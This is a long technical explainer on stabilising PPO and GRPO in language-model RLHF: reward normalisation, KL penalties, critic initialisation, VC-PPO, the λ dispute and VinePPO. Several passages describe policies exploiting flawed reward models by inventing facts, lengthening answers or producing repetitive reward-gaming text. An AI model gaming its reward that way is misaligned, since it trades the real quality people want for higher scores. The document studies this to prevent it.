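GRPO, now one of the most common alternatives to PPO, is also hard to reproduce. *Rollout Cards* (2026) documents that GRPO's default settings differ without warning between three popular open-source training frameworks, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. TRL alone offers five incompatible variants, so two papers that both report training "with GRPO" may not be comparable. Supporting software can also affect results. OpenRLHF users reported that reward curves diverged on the same seed between two minor versions of vLLM, the library that generates the text. In verl, one reported fault made the model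 return empty responses while training continued as normal.

The frameworks also change quickly. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, searched the histories of seven of them and counted 426 times that developers added or removed a reinforcement learning option or changed its default. Different frameworks often use different names for the same option. Some defaults change the method substantially. For example, TRL sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so anyone who doesn't change it trains without the penalty that Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams both used.

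## How do reward normalisation, clipping and the KL penalty affect stability?

The effect of the KL penalty's weight, β, depends on the scale of the reward. PPO subtracts β times the KL divergence from the score, so at β = 0.05 a one-point gain in score offsets 20 nats of divergence from the reference model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If a developer doubles every score without changing β, the same improvement in the text offsets 40 nats, which has the same effect as halving β.

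The same KL coefficient, β, can give a tighter or looser penalty depending on the spread of the reward model's scores. In their 2024 summarisation project, Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 at every model size, but the standard deviation of the scores on validation summaries was 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter reward model, 1.36 for the 2.8-billion and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion. A summary scoring one standard deviation above average could therefore offset the penalty on 33, 27 or 38 nats of drift, respectively. By this measure, the penalty was about 40% looser for the largest model than for the middle one.

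The scale of the reward also affects the size of the updates. Multiplying every advantage by ten makes the policy gradient ten times as large. Adam offsets much of this increase because it divides by the recent size of the gradients, but its running average takes hundreds of steps to adjust, so a batch with unusually large rewards can still cause an unusually large step. The critic has to predict the rewards, so multiplying them by ten also multiplies its squared error by a hundred.

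### Four ways to rescale a reward

Researchers use the term "reward normalisation" for several operations. In the formulas below, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation, and their subscripts show which data they are computed from.

| Operation | Formula | When the program computes the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the reward model | $R' = (R-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$ | Once, before PPO starts |
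| Reward scaling | $R' = R/\sigma_{\text{run}}$ | Continuously, from a running discounted sum of rewards |
| Normalising and clipping | $R' = \text{clip}\big((R-\mu)/\sigma,\,-\delta,\,\delta\big)$ | For each batch, or from the history of the run |
| Whitening | $x' = (x-\mu_B)/\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+10^{-8}}$, with $\mu_B$ added back for rewards | For each minibatch |

Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward model so that its scores for the original language model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If those responses average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a raw score of 5 becomes 1. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during PPO. Without a common scale, each new version would have changed the effective strength of the KL penalty. The summarisation projects only shifted the scores, without rescaling them.

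The order of rescaling the reward and subtracting the KL penalty also matters. Ziegler's code whitens the combined reward, which scales the score and the penalty by the same factor and keeps their relative weight unchanged. If the program instead normalises the score before subtracting the penalty, β applies to scores measured in standard deviations, so a value of β is easier to reuse with another reward model. But if the standard deviation is a running estimate, the penalty's effective weight changes during training even though β stays fixed.

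### Why rewards keep their mean and advantages lose theirs

Ziegler's code, which Huang and colleagues documented in 2023, subtracts the mean from advantages but leaves the mean in rewards. This is because subtracting a constant from every token's reward would lower the total reward of a long response more than that of a short one.

Suppose a batch has two responses and there is no KL penalty. Response A has two tokens and scores 1.0, so its per-token rewards are 0 and 1.0. Response B has four tokens and scores 1.2, so its per-token rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1.2. The six rewards have a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.52.

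| Treatment of the rewards | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Whitened, mean removed | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Whitened, mean added back | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Divided by the standard deviation only | 1.92 | 2.30 |

With the mean removed, the better response scores far lower, only because it is longer. Adding the mean back reduces this distortion but does not eliminate it, because the whitened reward $(x-\mu)/\sigma+\mu$ equals $x/\sigma + \mu(1-1/\sigma)$, which still adds a constant to every token, here about −0.34. The two responses keep their original order only when the rewards are divided by the standard deviation and nothing is subtracted.

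Every response in Ziegler's style tasks had 24 tokens, so adding a constant to each token's reward could not favour one response over another. It can when responses vary in length, as summaries do. When Huang's team switched on reward whitening in the 2024 project, the summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. The leftover constant may be the cause, since it penalises length whenever the mean reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, but the team did not test this. Among summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening. Most of the apparent loss of quality therefore came from the change in length, and the judge may favour longer summaries.

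Each advantage is the weight on a single token, so advantages don't add up in this way. Subtracting the same number from all of them only changes the baseline and leaves the average gradient essentially unchanged. The shift is often useful. Suppose the critic underestimates every value and four tokens get advantages of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Training would make all four more likely. After whitening, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes only the two better tokens more likely. If the critic is exact, a policy's advantages average zero, so a mean well above zero in a large batch mostly reflects an error in the critic.

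However, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. If a batch contains almost no useful differences and its advantages are all between −0.01 and 0.01, whitening scales them up to the usual size, and the policy takes a full-sized step based on noise.

### Zheng's tests of each control

Zheng and colleagues tried most of these operations on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model that they had fine-tuned on a million instructions. They ran PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. Plain PPO led to the pattern collapse described earlier, a form of over-optimisation.

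Such a policy may be able to exploit the errors in their reward models. Where the Chinese model disagreed most with human labellers, it gave higher scores to longer answers that contained invented facts. The English model gave lower scores to answers saying that information was lacking. When someone asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, it scored an answer describing the dish as a kind of porridge above a request for more details.

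The team found three warning signs that need no human judges: the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, responses got longer and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a sharp fall suggests that the policy has settled on a few fixed patterns. The distribution of rewards kept its shape while training was stable and later grew a long tail of extreme scores. The team suggested that the best version of a policy appears before that tail does.

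They then added controls to plain PPO and watched these signs.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Training followed the same course with and without it |
| Normalising rewards and clipping them tightly | Stable for a while, but the warning signs kept growing |
| Normalising advantages and clipping them tightly | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with β = 0.05 | Long runs stayed stable |
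| Entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens | Could work, but a 10% change in one threshold made runs fail |
| Different limits for PPO's own clipping | Little effect, and less stable than with a KL penalty |
| Different limits on the size of the gradient | No clear difference |

Reward scaling failed here, unlike in robotics, where it was one of the additions in OpenAI's PPO code. It might do little if the program also whitens advantages. Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies both the advantages and their standard deviation by that constant, which cancels when whitening divides one by the other. The scale then affects only the critic and the balance with the KL penalty, and the plain version had no KL penalty.

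The tightest clipping the team described, δ = 0.3, limits rewards to within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of them fall outside that range, so most responses get either the maximum or the minimum reward, and an extremely high score earns no more than a slightly good one. But as the policy improves its scores, the average rises too, and a response must beat the new average to earn the maximum. The policy can therefore always gain by raising its scores further, which may be why clipping delayed the collapse without preventing it. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training, but the team warned that those rewards did not mean better answers.

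The KL penalty works differently because it measures drift from a fixed reference model, so it grows as the policy moves further away. Combined with reward clipping, it also limits how far the best policy can drift. Suppose rewards are clipped to [−δ, δ] and the penalty has coefficient β. The reference model incurs no penalty and earns at least −δ, while no policy can earn more than δ before the penalty. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most $2\delta/\beta$. With β = 0.05, that is 12 nats for δ = 0.3 and 40 nats for δ = 1. A real run can exceed this limit for a while, but its reward after the penalty is then lower than the reference model's.

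Combining controls did not always help. Constraints on the advantages and on the critic's loss interfered with each other, and only two of the combinations converged. One used reward scaling with clipping in the critic's loss, and the other normalised and clipped both rewards and advantages. Another experiment treated all text as if the reference model had written it. With a KL penalty, this made training even more stable, but the final policy was worse.

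### PPO-max

Zheng's team combined the most effective choices into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips each reward using the mean and variance recorded so far, then subtracts the KL penalty. The critic starts from the reward model and trains on its own before PPO begins. PPO-max also limits the size of gradients, clips the critic's loss and keeps only a small buffer of past responses, so that the policy trains on fairly recent text. Finally, it mixes in some ordinary language-model training, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, to preserve the model's general abilities.

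A run with this recipe remained stable for 10,000 steps. Human annotators compared the resulting English model with the supervised model it started from. They preferred the PPO model's answers on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the supervised model's on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the PPO model's answers 44% of the time and the supervised model's 30% of the time. The rest were ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, the English model's share of losses to ChatGPT on harmlessness fell from 45% before PPO to 24% after it, and the Chinese model's fell from 37% to 29%.

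PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions across 52 subjects. Adding pretraining data made the drop smaller.

These results show that PPO-max can improve a chat model over a long run, but not how much each ingredient contributed, because people compared the finished model with the supervised one and not with versions that lacked one ingredient. The team also wrote that they had prioritised stability over final performance.

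### Choosing and computing the KL penalty

Published values of β vary widely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang's team found that 0 and 2 both gave poor results and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Zheng's team cites a project at Anthropic that used 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect. At that value, a one-point gain in score offsets a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, so the result is unsurprising if the scores had an ordinary spread. At β = 2, the same gain offsets only half a nat, so the policy can hardly change. Each time Zheng's team raised β, both the reward and the distance from the reference model fell.

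Stability also depends on how the KL penalty is computed. The standard penalty for a token is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. A common alternative, $q - 1 - \log q$, has the same average and is never negative. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared the two as penalties within the reward. Training was stable with the standard form, whose gradient is correct on average, but collapsed with the alternative, whose gradient is biased.

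A single token shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy has lowered a token's probability to 0.1, where the reference model gives it 0.4, so that $q = 4$. The standard penalty is −1.39, a small bonus that raises the token's probability back towards 0.4. The alternative is +1.61, so PPO penalises the policy for choosing the token and pushes its probability further down. If the policy has instead raised a token from 0.1 to 0.4, the alternative charges only 0.64. The penalty is therefore harshest on the tokens that the policy already produces too rarely. (GRPO usually puts a KL term in the loss instead of the reward, which changes the gradient again.)

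### Adjusting β during training

The controller that Ziegler's team used to hold the policy near a target distance from the reference model follows the rule

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

OpenAI's code for the style tasks starts with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.15 and a KL target of 6 nats. If the KL is 9 nats, it is 50% over the target. The update rule clips this error to 0.2 and multiplies β by 1.02, which raises it to 0.153. If the KL is instead 5.4 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls from 0.15 to 0.1485.

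Because of the clip, the rule raises β by the same proportion whether the KL divergence is 7.2 nats or 60. Even when the policy stays far above the target, β takes 35 updates to double. A run of two million responses in batches of 1,024 has about 1,950 updates, so the controller has time to correct a gradual drift, but it reacts too slowly to stop a sudden rise such as the spike to 17.5 nats that Huang and colleagues saw with PyTorch's Adam.

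The controller's slow reaction can also cause trouble later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the controller started at β = 0.05 and the reward began to fall midway through training. By then the policy had moved far from the reference model, and the penalty had grown large enough to dominate the reward. Without the controller, PPO reached a higher reward but with a much larger KL divergence. Some of that reward may have come from exploiting the reward model, so the drop in the runs with the controller is not clearly a failure.

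A controller still needs tuning, because someone has to choose the target and the starting β. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still searched for a starting β between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because the researchers had found that such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

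### Larger batches and a moving reference model

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference comparisons without reinforcement learning. It also examines what makes PPO work well, by starting from a basic version and successively adding advantage normalisation, a larger batch and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Normalisation made training more stable, and the larger batch gave the biggest improvement, especially on code generation.

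Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, with the noise shrinking with the square root of the number of responses. They may matter even more for code, because the reward usually depends only on whether a program passes its tests, and on hard problems few attempts pass. If 2% of attempts succeed, about 27% of batches of 64 contain no success at all. The policy then has no correct program to learn from, and whitening magnifies whatever differences remain. With 512 attempts per batch, only about one batch in 30,000 contains no success.

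The moving reference model is an exponential moving average of the policy:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta,$$

where α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99, for example, the reference covers half the distance to a stationary policy in 69 updates. The KL penalty then limits how quickly the policy moves away from its recent past, but no longer how far it can get from the supervised model. This also removes the ceiling of $2\delta/\beta$ on the distance from the starting point. That is a reasonable trade when the reward comes from running tests on a program. It is riskier with a learned reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy's text becomes less like the text it was trained on.

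### Controls cannot repair a flawed reward model

Whitening, larger batches and limits on rewards all address updates that are too large or too noisy. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that gradient regularisation, a newer technique that penalises large or unstable gradients, also mainly controls the size of updates. If the reward model scores invented facts higher, smaller updates only make the policy learn to invent facts more slowly.

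The KL penalty seems different, because it can halt the drift altogether. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested whether it also improves the policy. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges. The researchers used its labels to train smaller reward models, ran PPO against those and measured the resulting policies with the gold model. Whatever the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending the run sooner would have done. At a given gold score, the penalty widened the gap between the smaller model's score and the gold score, so the team set the penalty coefficient β to zero in their other PPO experiments.

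The curve has a simple form. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rises and falls as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The score is back to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. Since $d$ is a square root, the policy loses its entire gain by the time its KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak. The location of the peak depends on the reward model, so a safe KL target for one project may be far too high for another.

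*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Those methods use neither PPO nor a separate reward model, so neither can be the sole cause of over-optimisation. Penalising length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

This also explains how a KL penalty could stabilise Zheng's long runs without preventing over-optimisation. If β is large enough, the policy stops before or near the peak, and further training does little harm. If β is too small for the reward model, the policy goes past the peak even though the penalty is working as intended.

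The two over-optimised 1-billion-parameter runs in Huang's 2024 project fit this account. They ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalties were only 2.5 and 4.25 points, or about 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations of that reward model's validation scores. The policies gained more than that in score, so drifting from the reference model raised their total reward even though the summaries were poor. A larger β would have kept these policies closer to readable English without changing how the reward model scored summaries.

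Collecting new human comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kind of text the policy currently writes. When Ziegler's team tried this on summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on text from the original language model. On the simpler task of writing in a positive tone, the two methods did equally well.

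## Why is the value head hard to train?

The critic has to predict, from an unfinished response, the score that the finished response will receive. Suppose the reward for a maths problem is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The true value of a half-written solution is then the probability that the policy, continuing from that point, reaches the correct answer. If that probability is 0.3, the critic should predict 0.3, but its training target is the outcome of a single continuation, which is either 0 or 1. The data almost never contains a second continuation from the same point, because two responses to the same prompt usually diverge within a few tokens. The critic can therefore learn to predict 0.3 only by generalising from similar texts.

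The correct prediction also changes during training, since it depends on what the current policy would write next. If the policy improves until it succeeds half the time, a critic's old prediction of 0.3 is 0.2 too low. At λ = 1, every advantage computed from that prediction is 0.2 too high.

### Where the critic starts

Developers usually make a critic by copying an existing language model and replacing its output layer with a value head, rather than training one from scratch. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), they usually copy the supervised model, or the reward model if there is one.

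A new value head with zero or very small weights predicts roughly zero everywhere, so the only sizeable one-step error is at the last token, where it equals the final reward. At λ = 1, every token's advantage equals that reward, so PPO starts out as if it had no baseline, and its advantage estimates are noisy but unbiased. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of the reward, so at first only the last few dozen tokens get much training signal. Starting from the supervised model gives the critic useful representations of the text, but the value head still has to learn to predict the reward from them.

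Huang and colleagues followed Stiennon's team in initializing the critic from the reward model, which already reads a response and outputs a number. They said this improves the first policy updates and reduces drift. But the critic needs a prediction at every token, and a reward model's outputs are meaningful only at the end of a finished response. In every example that Huang's team examined, the outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative.

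According to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the critic gives early words low values because a response scores worse the less of it has been written. A good critic would give even the first word a high value if the policy usually goes on to write a good summary.

### How a low start shortens responses

A four-token response illustrates the effect on the advantages. Suppose the critic, copied from a reward model, predicts values of −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the final reward is 0.

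| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| One-step error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 3.71 | 2.85 | 1.95 | 1 |

Every one-step error is +1, because each additional token makes the text look more complete. Each token's advantage adds up the errors from that token onward, so the first token gets nearly four times the advantage of the last, although nothing about the tokens justifies the difference. Whitening subtracts the same number from all four advantages and rescales them, so the early tokens still have larger advantages than the later ones.

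At λ = 1 the advantages would be 4, 3, 2 and 1, an even steeper slope, but they would do less harm. The critic's prediction would serve only as a baseline, and a bad baseline adds noise without changing the average gradient. At λ = 0.95 the advantage also includes the critic's later predictions, which depend on the token the policy chose, so their errors can change the average gradient.

Inaccurate predictions from the critic can make training favour giving up early over solving the problem. Suppose the critic predicts −4 at some point in a solution, and its predictions would rise evenly to 0 over the next 400 tokens. If the policy stops immediately with a wrong answer and a reward of −1, the token that ends the response has an advantage of −1 − (−4) = 3. If the policy instead writes those 400 tokens and then gives a correct answer with a reward of 1, each one-step error on the way is only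 0.01. At λ = 0.95, these errors add up to an advantage of about 0.2 for the decision to continue, and the final reward contributes almost nothing. At λ = 1, continuing would have an advantage of 5, so training would correctly favour it.

Yuan's team observed such a collapse when they trained a model to solve hard maths problems with a long chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before it answers. As soon as PPO training began, the responses became much shorter and the test scores fell. The reward came from a program that checks only the final answer and doesn't favour short responses, so the team looked for the cause in the advantages. They found a strong correlation between a token's position and the bias in its advantage, with earlier tokens biased further upwards.

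### How the reward signal fades

A λ below 1 also weakens the critic's training. The critic's usual target is the advantage plus its old prediction, which gives the final reward a weight of λ raised to the number of remaining steps. With λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.006 when 100 tokens remain and about $5\times10^{-23}$ when 1,000 remain. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions for later tokens, so early in a long response the critic is trained mostly to match its predictions for the next few dozen tokens.

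The default of 0.95 came from robotics and games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. In RLHF the reward usually arrives once, at the end. The default still did little harm in the summarisation projects because the responses were short. In a 53-token summary, the final reward keeps a weight of about 7% even at the first token.

### The two repairs in VC-PPO

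Yuan's team at ByteDance proposed a fix for each problem and called the combined method Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. To correct the bad start, they pre-train the critic on responses from a frozen policy. The critic learns to predict the final rewards with λ = 1 until its error levels off. To stop the signal from fading, they also use λ = 1 for the critic's targets during PPO training, so the target at every token is the final reward. They use a lower λ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise.

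They tested this on Qwen2.5 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned briefly on a few dozen examples of the required format. The training problems came from past years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, and included some artificially constructed hard problems. The test problems came from the two most recent years of the AIME. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with no KL penalty. Most comparisons limited the context to about 8,000 tokens.

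| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% | 70.0% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% | 73.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% | 76.7% |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO solved 48.8% of the AIME problems on one attempt, and GRPO solved 38.9%. The advantage was mostly limited to competition maths. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 49.4% to 48.8%, and VC-PPO was slightly ahead on Codeforces programming problems, by 12.8% to 12.6%. With both methods at 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME and plain PPO scored 5.6%. The paper's summary reports a larger gain, from 5.6 to 49.0, because it compares PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO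 at 16,000.

The experiments support some parts of the recipe better than others. Lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.99 raised the score by 12.5 points with nothing else changed. It is also fairly clear that pre-training the critic helped, because it eliminated the collapse in length. The amount of pre-training affected the AIME score, which after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suspected that the critic had overfitted in the longest pre-training run.

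The evidence for setting the critic's λ to 1 is weaker. Yuan and colleagues report a run without separate λ values, but its AIME scores are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 for both networks, so it seems to show the effect of setting the policy's λ too high. They report no run with a pre-trained critic and λ = 0.95 for that critic. Their ablation table also has no run that keeps the separate λ values and omits only the pre-training, although the text describes a notable drop when either is missing.

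The team also argue that using a different λ for the critic adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true of the critic's prediction at the current token, which is only a baseline. But when the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions bias it. The recipe works if pre-training and better targets make those errors small enough.

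### The disagreement over λ

About a month after VC-PPO, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite view of λ = 1, concluding in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a λ below 1 is critical for robust PPO training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with λ = 1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward stayed at −0.5. From about step 100, the returns, which are the critic's training targets, grew exponentially. On four easier problems, the returns briefly fell too low, and the responses took far more training steps to shorten than in similar runs with λ = 0.95.

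Their mathematical argument concerns how errors accumulate. When one adds up all the advantages in a response, the one-step error at token $k$ (counting from zero) appears with the weight

$$w_k = 1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^k.$$

The weight of the one-step error at token $k$ (counting from 0), summed over all the advantages that include it, never exceeds 20 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 it is $k+1$, so in a response of 20,000 tokens each late error is counted thousands of times. If every one-step error before the last token is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the error in the average advantage can reach about $\varepsilon T/2$, where $T$ is the length of the response. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 20,000 tokens, that is 10, far more than any reward in the experiments.

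This is a worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and the critic's predictions drift by 20 points over a single response. An ordinary value head can output any number, so nothing rules out such a drift. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that an ordinary head did predict values outside the possible range, though much less extreme ones. Their rewards were always 0 or 1. They made such predictions impossible by passing the head's output $z$ through a function that stays within the limits:

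$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z\right).$$

With this change, a run that had been unstable learned to solve nearly all its training problems.

Accumulated errors don't explain why the returns grew exponentially, however. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the growth to a difference between the critic's early and late predictions that remains in the target. But Qi and colleagues show that if the only reward comes at the end and λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the target is exactly the final reward. In the run that overflowed, the target should have been −0.5 at every token of every response, which is the easiest prediction for a critic to learn.

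Several differences between the experiments could still matter.

| | Model | Training problems | Start of the critic | Result with λ = 1 for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | Many past and constructed competition problems | Pre-trained on responses from a frozen policy | High scores, best with a policy λ of 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Fatemi and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Four that the model never solved | Predictions near zero | Returns grew exponentially |
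| Qi and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | 1,460 that the model could solve | No pre-training | Stable, after a change to the policy's clipping |

Qi's team used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Fatemi's and found no benefit from warming up the critic on their small dataset, so model size and the lack of pre-training are probably not enough to cause an overflow. Their first run, with ordinary PPO, did collapse at λ = 1, but changing the limit on policy updates fixed this without changes to the critic. The remaining differences are the four unsolvable problems, the very long responses and the code. A KL penalty applied at each token would also change the returns, but on average it would lower them. Exponential growth suggests a loop in which the critic's predictions feed into their own targets, and a correct λ = 1 calculation has no such loop. The most likely explanation is therefore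 an implementation detail, although no experiment has confirmed it.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their dispute is only about the critic. Fatemi's team changed λ for both networks at once, and their argument about accumulating errors applies to the policy's updates. Yuan's team also found values below 1 clearly better for the policy.

How the critic is initialised may also explain why λ = 0.95 had opposite effects on response length. Fatemi and colleagues argue that with λ below 1, PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative, and their responses did get longer on the unsolved problems. Yuan's responses got shorter, even though plain PPO was getting most answers wrong. Fatemi's argument holds only if the final reward is larger in magnitude than the total change in the critic's predictions over the response. That is plausible for a critic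 that starts near zero, but if the predictions rise from −4 to 0, the change is four times the size of a reward of −1.

A low policy λ still has a drawback, because it makes the policy depend on the critic's errors. In Qi's experiments, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 for both networks made a stable run unstable. Returning the critic to λ = 1 while keeping the policy at 0.99 made learning steadier and faster. This result supports VC-PPO's separate settings more directly than the original ablations do. With these separate settings, the model learned its training problems fastest, but its accuracy on new AIME problems fell after an early peak. Setting λ = 1 for both networks avoided that fall but made training slower.

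The best compromise was to adjust the policy's λ to the response length $L$, an idea from VC-PPO's successor VAPO:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With α = 0.4, λ is 0.9975 for a 1,000-token response and about 0.9997 for an 8,000-token one. In both cases, the last one-step error has a weight of about 8% in the first token's advantage, close to the 7% it has in a 53-token summary with λ = 0.95.

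### Critics that fail after a good start

Pre-training fits the critic to the initial policy, but problems can still appear later. In *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), critics that had trained alone for 30 steps still destabilised PPO. The paper's main experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens.

Many developers leave out of training any response that reaches the length limit before it finishes, because the reward for an incomplete answer is a poor guide to its quality. If they leave these responses out of the critic's training as well as the policy's, the critic learns to predict the average reward of finished responses only. Suppose half the responses to a problem are truncated and score 0, and the others average 0.6. The true value of the prompt is 0.3, but the critic predicts 0.6. A finished response that scores 0.5 then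 has an advantage of −0.1 instead of +0.2, so training makes it less likely even though it scored above the true average.

In Zhou's run, the average score of finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. Keeping all responses in both the policy's and the critic's updates led to repeated collapses. Training was most stable with truncated responses left out of the policy's updates but kept in the critic's, though even in that run the reward fell sharply near step 160.

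The team trace part of the remaining instability to differences between prompts. For a value head that multiplies the internal state $h$ by a set of weights, the average squared size of the gradient is

$$\|h\|^2\Big[\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)\Big].$$

The bracket contains both the critic's error and the random variation in rewards. As the critic improves, the error shrinks but the variation stays. If one prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 10 and another's have a standard deviation of 1, the first contributes about 100 times as much to the squared gradient even when both predictions are perfect, so the noisiest prompts can dominate the critic's updates. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. They also use somewhat smaller batches for the critic so that, with gradient size limited, each outlier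 affects fewer responses. With all three changes, the best validation score was higher than plain PPO's by a relative 14.9% on programming, 2.3% on maths and 9.5% on search tasks. Each result comes from a single run.

### Does the critic learn anything token by token?

Methods without a critic usually give every token in a response the same advantage. The main reason to use a critic is that it could reward the step that solved the problem and penalise the one that introduced a mistake. To do this, its predictions must rise and fall at the right places within a response.

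Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how accurately the critic predicts value. A language model can resume from any partial text, so they had the policy complete solutions to competition maths problems 256 times from every reasoning step, and used the share of correct answers as the true value of that step. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of that share. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's accuracy started low and eventually reached 65%. The critic often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones.

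The team tested whether the critic could rank possible next steps correctly even if its values were inaccurate. They sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The team suggested that the critic can rely on memorisation for early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied.

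These critics did reasonably well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in rewards that a critic predicts. They scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score high without learning anything about individual steps, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 from the problem alone has an explained variance of 0.64.

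The measure is even less reliable when the critic's λ is below 1. In Qi's experiments, it quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable, because the critic's targets were largely its own earlier predictions. It fell to a more believable level when the team measured it against the actual rewards.

Kazemnejad's team replaced the critic with sampling to find out whether better value estimates would help. Their method, VinePPO, samples nine extra continuations from the policy at each reasoning step and uses their average reward as the step's value. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. The team kept all the other settings they had tuned for PPO, including a λ of 1, which had worked best in a search from 0.95 to 1.

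VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two sets of maths problems with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Generating the extra text made each round up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth as many steps and a third of the time with the small model, and in just over a third as many steps and two-thirds of the time with the large one.

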